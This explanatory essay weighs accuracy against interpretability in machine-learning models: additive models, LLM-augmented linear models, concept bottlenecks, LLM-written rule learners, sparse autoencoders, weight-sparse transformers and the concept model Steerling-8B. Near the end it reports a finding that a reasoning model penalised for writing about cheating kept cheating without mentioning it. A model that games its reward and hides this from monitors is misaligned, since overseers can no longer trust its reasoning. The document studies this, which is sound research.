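The averages hide large differences between datasets. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many variables dominate. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, shows how much even interactions between pairs of variables can affect accuracy. The middle column gives the typical error in predicting bicycle rentals (lower is better). The last column gives the chance that a model ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it (higher is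 better).

| Model | Bicycle rentals | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| BAM (15 simple pair maps) | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| Decision tree | 58.6 | 0.656 |

On the diabetes data, a linear model does almost as well as any other model in the table. On the bicycle rental data, adding pairs of features halves EBM's error, presumably because demand at 8 a.m. depends on whether people are going to work.

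But Koike argues that EBM's pair maps are often too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge. EBM's default setting also allows five times as many pairs as variables, so the bicycle model, with 13 variables, may have 65 maps as well as 13 curves. BAM allows only smooth hills and dips, and it used 15 maps for the bicycle data. Its higher error on that data shows a trade-off between accuracy and ease of interpretation even among transparent models.

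Koike's decision tree is a poor test of small trees because it used default settings, which let a tree keep growing until it fits the training data almost perfectly. This probably explains its bad result on diabetes. TabArena includes no single trees. Billa and colleagues tested small trees, along with EBM and 14 other interpretable methods, on 216 datasets, but did not compare them with opaque models. They found no stable ranking of the methods for classification, so a developer has to try several. Methods that search explicitly for small models also took much longer to train, so a simple, accurate model may exist, as Rudin argued, but take a long time to find.

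### Using a language model to set phrase weights

Transparent models work less well on text than on tabular data. A linear model can give every word and short phrase its own weight, but most phrases are too rare for it to learn a reliable weight. In one dataset of financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases appeared only once in the training data.

Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, get around this with a method called Aug-Linear:

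1. Split each training text into words and short phrases.
2. Run each phrase separately through a language model to get an *embedding* $\phi(x_i)$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Add up the embeddings for each text, and fit a linear model with a single weight vector $w$ to the totals.
4. Calculate $w \cdot \phi(x_i)$ for every phrase, store the results in a dictionary, and stop using the language model.

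The score for a text is then a sum of stored numbers:

$$\text{score} = \beta + \sum_i w \cdot \phi(x_i)$$

Take the phrase "not very good" in a film review, with invented numbers. If its embedding is (0.1, 1.0) and $w = (1, -2)$, its weight is $0.1 - 2.0 = -1.9$. The model also counts the shorter phrases inside it:

| Phrase | Weight |
|---|---|
| not | −0.8 |
| very | +0.1 |
| good | +0.9 |
| not very | −1.1 |
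| very good | +1.3 |
| not very good | −1.9 |

With $\beta = 0$, the total is −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance that the review is positive. The three single words alone would give +0.2, or 55%.

Because similar phrases have similar embeddings, the method can also assign weights to phrases absent from the training data. Singh and colleagues trained a version on phrases of one or two words and used it to estimate weights for three-word phrases. These weights had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary linear model trained on three-word phrases.

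The table compares accuracy on four datasets. BERT is a language model from 2018.

| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 (film reviews) | Emotion in tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear model | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 92.9% |

Aug-Linear closed about half of the accuracy gap with BERT. The comparison is unusually direct because Singh and colleagues took Aug-Linear's embeddings from a BERT model fine-tuned on the same data. Anyone who builds Aug-Linear this way already has the more accurate, opaque model, and loses about five percentage points of accuracy by using the readable one instead.

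Using BERT only for the difficult texts can reduce this loss of accuracy. When Aug-Linear classified the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT classified the rest, average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. On a different task, predicting brain activity from the words a person had just heard, Aug-Linear was more accurate than the BERT baseline.

The dictionary may hold over 100,000 phrases, too many for anyone to read, but an auditor can look up every phrase that affected a given decision. Not every linear model can be audited this way. *LinguaSynth* (Zhang and Mo, 2025) raised the accuracy of a linear news classifier from 82.2% to 84.9%, mostly by adding 600 embedding coordinates. An auditor can see the weight of each coordinate, but the coordinates have no names, so the weights explain very little.

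Singh and colleagues also tried decision trees. Their Aug-Tree starts with a phrase that splits the data well, uses GPT-3 to generate similar phrases, and keeps those that don't make the split worse. Aug-Tree improved on ordinary trees, but every kind of tree they tested was less accurate than the linear models.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

A *concept bottleneck* makes a model score named concepts and then base its prediction only on those scores. A classifier for hotel reviews might score "slow service" and "clean rooms", then combine the two scores with a linear model. Early versions needed people to choose the concepts and label examples of each.

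LaBo, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023 for classifying images, gets its concepts from a language model. GPT-3 writes many short descriptions of each class, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and an algorithm selects a varied set that separates the classes. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well each description fits an image, and a linear layer turns the scores into a prediction. With one training image per class, LaBo was 11.7% more accurate than an opaque linear classifier on the image embeddings. With more data, their accuracy was comparable.

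Good accuracy does not show that the scores measure what their names suggest. Let $e$ be CLIP's embedding of an image and let each row of $T$ be the embedding of one description. The concept scores are $Te$, and a linear layer $W$ gives

$$W(Te) = (WT)e$$

If there are at least as many descriptions as numbers in $e$, and their embeddings are varied enough, $WT$ can equal any matrix. The bottleneck can then copy any linear classifier on the embedding, whatever the descriptions mean. In 2023, Yan and colleagues found on eight datasets that large sets of random words worked almost as well as large sets of descriptions written by a language model. Using fewer descriptions makes this copying harder.

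Ludan and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2023, using GPT-4 to propose and score the concepts. On 12 datasets, their system rivalled GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt but did worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Its concept names can be misleading in a different way. If the scorer marks every angry review as mentioning slow service, the "slow service" score measures anger. To check for this, researchers could compare the scores with human labels, or rewrite reviews so that only the comments about service change.

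Unlike Aug-Linear, both systems need an opaque model for every prediction. A reader can see how the scores lead to the answer, but not how the opaque model produces the scores.

### Rules written by a coding model

In October 2026, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a language model write the whole predictor as a short list of rules. Their program, CLIPPER, adapts a 1999 rule learner called SLIPPER. Every training example has a weight, and the program repeats four steps:

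1. Draw up to 100 training examples, favouring those with high weights.
2. Show them to the language model and ask for one rule as a Python function, such as "married and a college graduate" for predicting a high income.
3. Test the rule on all the training data. With $p$ and $q$ as the total weights of the positive and negative examples it covers, its confidence is roughly $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln(p/q)$.
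4. Keep the rule if it improves enough on the default prediction. Multiply the weights of the positive examples it covers by $e^{-\alpha}$ and those of the negative ones by $e^{\alpha}$.

If $p = 0.18$ and $q = 0.02$, then $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.10$. Step 4 divides the positive weights by three and multiplies the negative ones by three, so both totals become 0.06. The same rule would now be useless, which pushes the language model to find a new one.

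To classify a person, the finished program adds a default score to the confidences of the rules that apply, without using the language model. If the default is −0.60 and only this rule applies, the total is +0.50, so the program predicts a high income.

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on yes-or-no versions of eight datasets from Kruschel and colleagues' study, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The table shows the average error on the seven larger datasets for different numbers of training examples. In this version of CLIPPER, the language model could check how many examples a draft rule covered, while SLIPPER searched all the training data.

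| Method | 100 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 24.8% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| SLIPPER | 26.2% | 23.9% | 22.4% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Same language model, all rules at once | 25.4% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.2% |

The language model helped most when data was scarce. Another version, which also received hints from SLIPPER's search, beat SLIPPER at every data size except 2,000. The search loop mattered more than the choice of language model. Six models tested inside CLIPPER had errors within 1.5 points of each other, while asking a language model for all the rules at once became clearly worse than CLIPPER as the data grew.

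Kumar and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of rules. The median was between 4.5 and 13.5 rules across versions and training sizes, few enough for a person to inspect. But with 2,000 examples, SLIPPER was more accurate than the version with hints and used fewer rules, averaging 8.9 compared with 16.0. The count also understates CLIPPER's complexity, because one Python function can contain several operations.

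The gains on text were much larger. On five datasets of spam and reviews, with 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for a decision tree, the strongest baseline. CLIPPER could use patterns in the raw text, while SLIPPER was given only which words occurred, but most of the gain remained without this advantage. When CLIPPER's rules could test only for words, its error was 16.4%.

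With 200 training examples, CLIPPER had an error of 8.0% on bank customers' questions. RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes rules, had an error of 39.7%, partly because its rules covered only about half of the questions.

The experiments show that language models can find readable classifiers that are better than the ones older programs found, especially for text. But all of the main baselines were rule learners or other interpretable methods, so the experiments do not show how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a readable classifier over LightGBM or a fine-tuned network.

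### Benchmarks the language model has already seen

Many of these datasets have been public for years, so a language model's training data may include them and articles that analyse them. The model could then write a good rule from memory instead of learning it from the examples. CLIPPER's format limits this problem because a dozen short rules cannot store the answers to thousands of test cases. But the rules can still contain a remembered cut-off, such as the age that best separates two groups in a famous dataset. A bottleneck that uses a language model to score every text has less protection, since the model might recognise a test case and the known answer might influence its scores.

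In the first of two checks, Kumar and colleagues used 1,138 abstracts of economics papers whose labels were published after Gemini's training data ended. CLIPPER still had the lowest error with 750 training examples, 6.9% compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER. Gemini may have read the abstracts, which were older, but it could not have memorised the labels.

In the second check, the researchers replaced the names of columns, categories and classes in the tabular data with meaningless codes. With 250 training examples, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The names evidently helped, and there are two possible explanations. A model given the column name "years of education" can use general knowledge about income, which would help just as much on a bank's private records. It can also use the names to identify a well-known dataset and draw on what others found in it, an advantage it would lose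 on private data. Because renaming removes both advantages, researchers would need to keep the meaningful names and test CLIPPER on data that has never been public to separate them.

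## What interpretability costs a language model

No short list of rules can write an essay or debug a program, so nobody has a readable model that can replace a neural network for open-ended text. Developers can still train the network under constraints that make parts of it readable, but it may then make worse predictions or need more computation to make equally good ones.

Researchers usually measure prediction by *loss*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more computation, so small differences matter. For ordinary language models, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found that the best achievable loss $L$ falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

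$$L \propto C^{-0.060}$$

A tenth of the compute therefore gives a loss about $10^{0.060} \approx 1.15$ times as high, so a constraint that raises loss by 15% wastes about nine-tenths of the compute.

### Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction

An SAE normally runs beside a model without changing its output. To measure how much the SAE misses, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using an SAE with 16 million features. The modified model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

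A common way of reporting this test makes the damage look trivial. It compares the SAE with deleting the activations altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 when the activations are deleted, and 2.3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The SAE has recovered 9.7 of the 10 points lost, or 97%. But a loss of 2.3 is 15% above the original, the same increase a tenfold cut in compute would cause.

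A working product can avoid this loss by using the original activations. The loss measures how much of the information the model uses is missing from the SAE's reconstruction. Allowing more features to be active at once reduces the loss but gives the reader more features to interpret at each token.

### Weight-sparse transformers

An SAE approximates a network trained without regard for interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead made the network itself easier to interpret. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

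To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while still meeting a fixed target for the loss, and they froze the removed parts at their average values. They called the remaining network a *circuit* and counted circuits with fewer connections as more interpretable.

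The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which the model uses to choose the closing mark.

A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. The researchers could predict that this design would fail on long lists, because the average shrinks as tokens are added. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which may be too weak to register. The model did make errors on very long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation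 of the circuit.

The measured relation between ability, circuit size and model size is as follows:

| Comparison | Ability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model against an ordinary model with equal loss | Equal | About 16 times smaller |
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

Total size here includes the weights that are zero. A larger matrix helps because it gives training more places to put the nonzero weights. Ten nonzero weights can be placed in 100 positions in about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways, and in 200 positions in about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ ways. So making a model sparser makes it easier to read but less capable, while making it larger improves both.

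The larger matrix takes more compute, though, because the training software still does calculations for the zeros. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. On the same hardware, if an ordinary model took one day to train, a comparable sparse model would take between three months and almost three years. Better software could reduce part of this gap. But graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units built for dense blocks of numbers, and scattered weights can't use those units well. On one common chip, they are about 16 times as fast as the other arithmetic units.

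The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They spent about a day on each of three small circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and doubted that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights can be interpreted without reference to a specific task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be, far more than in ordinary models. This strengthens the case that sparsity makes a network easier to interpret, but the tests again used small models, and the compute required is unchanged.

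A sparse model can also help explain an ordinary model without being deployed itself. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. When they changed the "quotation type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but this approach would let developers keep the efficient model and accept the inefficiency of a sparse one only where they want an explanation.

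### Concept-bottleneck language models

A person still has to work out what each part of a small circuit means. A concept bottleneck avoids this by starting with named concepts, but it loses any information those concepts leave out. For example, a film-review model that scores only "good acting" and "dull plot" can't use a complaint about the sound.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to add a side channel. The prediction becomes

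$$y = f(c, z)$$

where $c$ holds the concept scores and $z$ holds numbers without names. The danger is that $z$ does all the work. CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore uses adversarial training to strip information about the named concepts out of $z$. If the model needs to know that a text is about sport, it has to get this from the "sport" score.

Sun and colleagues reported that CB-LLM, which classifies texts through a bottleneck of named concepts, was about as accurate as ordinary models, and sometimes more accurate. But for one news dataset, the concepts included world, sport, business and technology news. These are nearly the same as the categories the classifier had to choose from, so the bottleneck would lose little of the information it needed.

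Writing text is much harder than classifying it. The concept "sport" does not determine whether the next word is "the" or "of", so a language model with only a few concepts has to send most of its information through the side channel. Good classification scores are therefore little evidence of how much performance a model would lose if its bottleneck had to explain most of what it writes.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

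Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026), uses far more concepts. It is an eight-billion-parameter *diffusion* language model, which fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. Guide Labs used language models to extract 33,732 concepts from millions of documents, then trained a labelling model to mark them in about 11 billion passages of training text.

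Just before the output, the model splits its activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the directions for named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is the same for about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other two leave out. The output layer is linear, so the score of any token splits in the same way. With $w$ as that token's output weights,

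$$\text{score} = s_k + s_u + s_\varepsilon, \qquad s_k = w \cdot \hat{k}, \quad s_u = w \cdot \hat{u}, \quad s_\varepsilon = w \cdot \varepsilon$$

Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 3.0, made up of 1.8 from a "football" concept, 0.7 from an unnamed concept and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing the football concept lowers the score to 1.2. If the only other candidate word has a score of 2.0, none of it from the football concept, the probability of "goal" falls from 73% to 31%.

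The arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the last step and does not explain why the 32 layers before that step activated "football". Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model at Guide Labs, acknowledge this and do not claim that a person could understand the whole network.

The three parts add up to $h$ however poor the concepts are, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. With useless concepts, nearly all of $h$ would be in $\varepsilon$. So the size of $\varepsilon$ matters more than the exactness of the sum.

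### How much the remainder carries

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a score that comes from concepts as

$$\text{concept share} = \frac{|s_k| + |s_u|}{|s_k| + |s_u| + |s_\varepsilon|}$$

In the "goal" example, this is 2.5/3.0, or 83%. Steerling's average was 85.1% after its main training, 87.6% after a further phase on a different mixture of text and 89.3% after instruction tuning. The remainder's share therefore fell from about 15% to 11%.

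These figures overstate the concepts' share in two ways. They include unnamed concepts, which have no label until somebody studies them. The formula also ignores signs, so parts that cancel each other still count in full. For example, if the named concepts add 4, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, the total score is 1, the same as the remainder, but the formula gives the concepts 89%.

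Removing the remainder is a better test. When Guide Labs removed it from the finished model, they found only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the remainder evidently matters little for those tasks once training is over.

The remainder matters much more during training. Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters with and without it. Without the remainder, the loss was clearly higher throughout training, and accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the remainder cut the model's advantage over chance by nearly half. They kept the remainder, so Steerling's good performance depends partly on a channel that nobody can read.

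### Tests that change only the constraint

The remainder experiment compared two versions of a concept model. To find the drawbacks of the concepts themselves, Madsen and colleagues trained matched families of models with and without concepts. Some were ordinary left-to-right models and others were diffusion models. Both models in each pair used the same data and underlying network.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which announced these results, describes a small, constant increase in loss from interpretability, with loss falling at the same slope for models with and without concepts as compute grows. The fitted slopes are not quite the same. For left-to-right models, loss fell with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.060}$ without concepts and $C^{-0.070}$ with them. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them.

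The concept models' loss fell faster with compute than that of ordinary models, but this is probably an artefact of giving every concept model the same huge set of concepts. That set took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, so the small concept models did unusually badly and the larger ones appear to improve faster. If the trend were real and continued, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the concept models' loss by about 2% relative to ordinary left-to-right models and about 4% relative to ordinary diffusion models, and the concept models would eventually overtake both.

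The limited range of compute in the tests is a bigger limitation. The listed budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, although Madsen and colleagues say that the tests cover three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models without concepts stop at $10^{20}$. Steerling used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, almost 250 times as many as the largest concept model in the tests.

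The researchers used the small models to forecast Steerling's loss, predicting 2.61 against an actual result of 2.72. This is a good forecast for a model so much larger, and it suggests that developers can plan a concept model in advance. Measuring how much the concepts hurt performance at that size would require an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without them. The evidence supports only the claim that the penalty showed no sign of growing in small models.

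A separate pair of short runs tested whether teaching Steerling to respond when someone steers it with a concept hurt its performance. None of its scores on five benchmarks changed by more than 1.6 percentage points. The improvement in steering was useful but limited. After the second training phase, steering scored 1.148 out of 2 for expressing a concept in fluent text, about the same as the 1.156 an earlier version scored when the prompt simply named the concept.

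### Comparisons with other laboratories' models

Guide Labs' best-known claim is that Steerling stays competitive with models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores, first across seven benchmarks and then across the same set without GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The last column gives average scores after instruction tuning, across six benchmarks that partly differ from the first seven.

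| Model | Compute | Seven benchmarks | Without GSM8K | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |

Steerling scores about 11% below the other models' average on the seven benchmarks, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Steerling had scored only 14.0% before the second training phase, which included a lot of mathematics. After instruction tuning, it scores 26% below the average of the others.

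LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model and is the same size. It beats Steerling by 10 points before instruction tuning and 21 points after. That gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone either, because the laboratories used different data and Madsen and colleagues describe making mistakes that had little to do with concepts. Late in the main training run, for example, the software masked so much of each text that the model's score on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, fell by about a quarter from its peak.

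These comparisons show that an eight-billion-parameter model with concepts can perform roughly as well as ordinary models from 2023, but they don't measure how much better the same model would have been without the concepts.

### Whether readability improves with size

Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale. In the small models, four measures improved with compute: how accurately the model detects labelled concepts, how little the named and unnamed parts overlap, the concepts' share of the output, and how well each concept's direction matches its name. For the last measure, a language model rates the match from 1 to 5 based on the words that the direction makes most likely.

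The training procedure directly rewards the first two and puts pressure on the third. Larger models usually get better at whatever training rewards, so these improvements are unsurprising. The match between directions and names is more interesting because no training signal rewarded it. Steerling scored 3.81 after instruction tuning, so many of its concepts promote roughly the right words.

Steerling's own training did not fully follow the trend. The measure of overlap, where lower is better, fell from 1.91 after the main run to 1.55 after the second phase, then rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. The version that people would talk to therefore had the most entangled concepts. None of the measures tests whether a person can predict a large model's behaviour better than a small one's.

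### Whether the labels name the causes

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the model's concept scores to match labels resembles "the Most Forbidden Technique", which means training on a model's internal signals. The model might learn to look interpretable while its named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The objection is wrong about the last step, because the concept scores feed into the output and removing one changes the token's score by a known amount. But a direction can affect the output without matching its label. Madsen and colleagues call this *leakage* and give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. An auditor who saw "sports" beside a hiring recommendation would identify the right direction but wrongly attribute its effect to sports alone.

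Guide Labs had people rate how well labels fit a concept after seeing only the words typical of it. The automatic labels scored 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other people scored 3.50. These ratings show that the automatic labels suit the text they came from, but they do not show what the corresponding directions in the trained model represent.

The training procedure guards against leakage by sometimes replacing the model's concept scores with the correct labels, which contain no extra information. The labels aren't available when the model is in use, so the developers had to phase out this substitution. In a test on the smaller model, phasing it out completely during the main training left the match between directions and names at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7, so they waited until the second phase. Label training continued after that, but training the model to predict text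 could also push other information into the scores.

It is also uncertain whether "football" explains the choice of "goal", because the layers before the split may select "goal" for some other reason and activate "football" along with it. Similarly, a bank can cite low income in a rejection letter when it based the decision on the applicant's postcode.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

Developers can also put the constraint on the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. When DeepSeek trained R1 in 2025, rewarding only the results led the model to mix languages in its reasoning. The company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language:

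$$r = \text{accuracy} + \text{share of words in the intended language}$$

A correct answer with 60% of its reasoning in English would receive a reward of 1.6, and a wrong answer with all of its reasoning in English would receive 1.0. DeepSeek reported that rewarding English reasoning made it easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

The loss of accuracy was greater when readers had to be able to check the reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could verify. Its accuracy rose, but by less than when they rewarded it only for correct answers. They called this difference a "legibility tax". When they rewarded only correct answers, however, people with limited time found the solutions harder to judge.

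Both methods make reasoning clearer without making it faithful, since a clear explanation can still leave out the hint that decided an answer. Training a model to avoid suspicious thoughts may even make its reasoning less faithful. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating could keep cheating without mentioning it. The researchers suggested that developers forgo such training on the reasoning and accept some loss of performance or polish.

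### Distance from the frontier

The interpretable models are far smaller than the leading ones. The makers of the strongest closed models do not publish their sizes, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, already had 671 billion parameters. It used 37 billion of them for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

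operations, more than 40 times Steerling's total. The gap in ability is also wide. After instruction tuning, Steerling solved 49% of GSM8K and 10% of MATH, a set of competition problems, while today's leading models solve nearly all of both.

Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to close this gap. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and to use what they learn there to understand larger networks. For frontier models, they suggest training sparse counterparts for narrow subjects such as deception or refusal and using bridges to link them to the full model.

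Madsen and colleagues are more optimistic and consider an interpretable frontier model feasible. They point out that the concept module takes up about 4% of Steerling and would take up less than 1% of a frontier model. This assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, but they also hope to expand it to millions. In the current design, each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would need

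$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 10^6 \approx 8.2 \times 10^9$$

parameters, as many as the whole of Steerling. Compression could reduce this. They already compress the unnamed concepts, which made that part about 15 times smaller with no measurable loss of ability, but in a small test the concepts' share of the output fell from about 90% to 80%.
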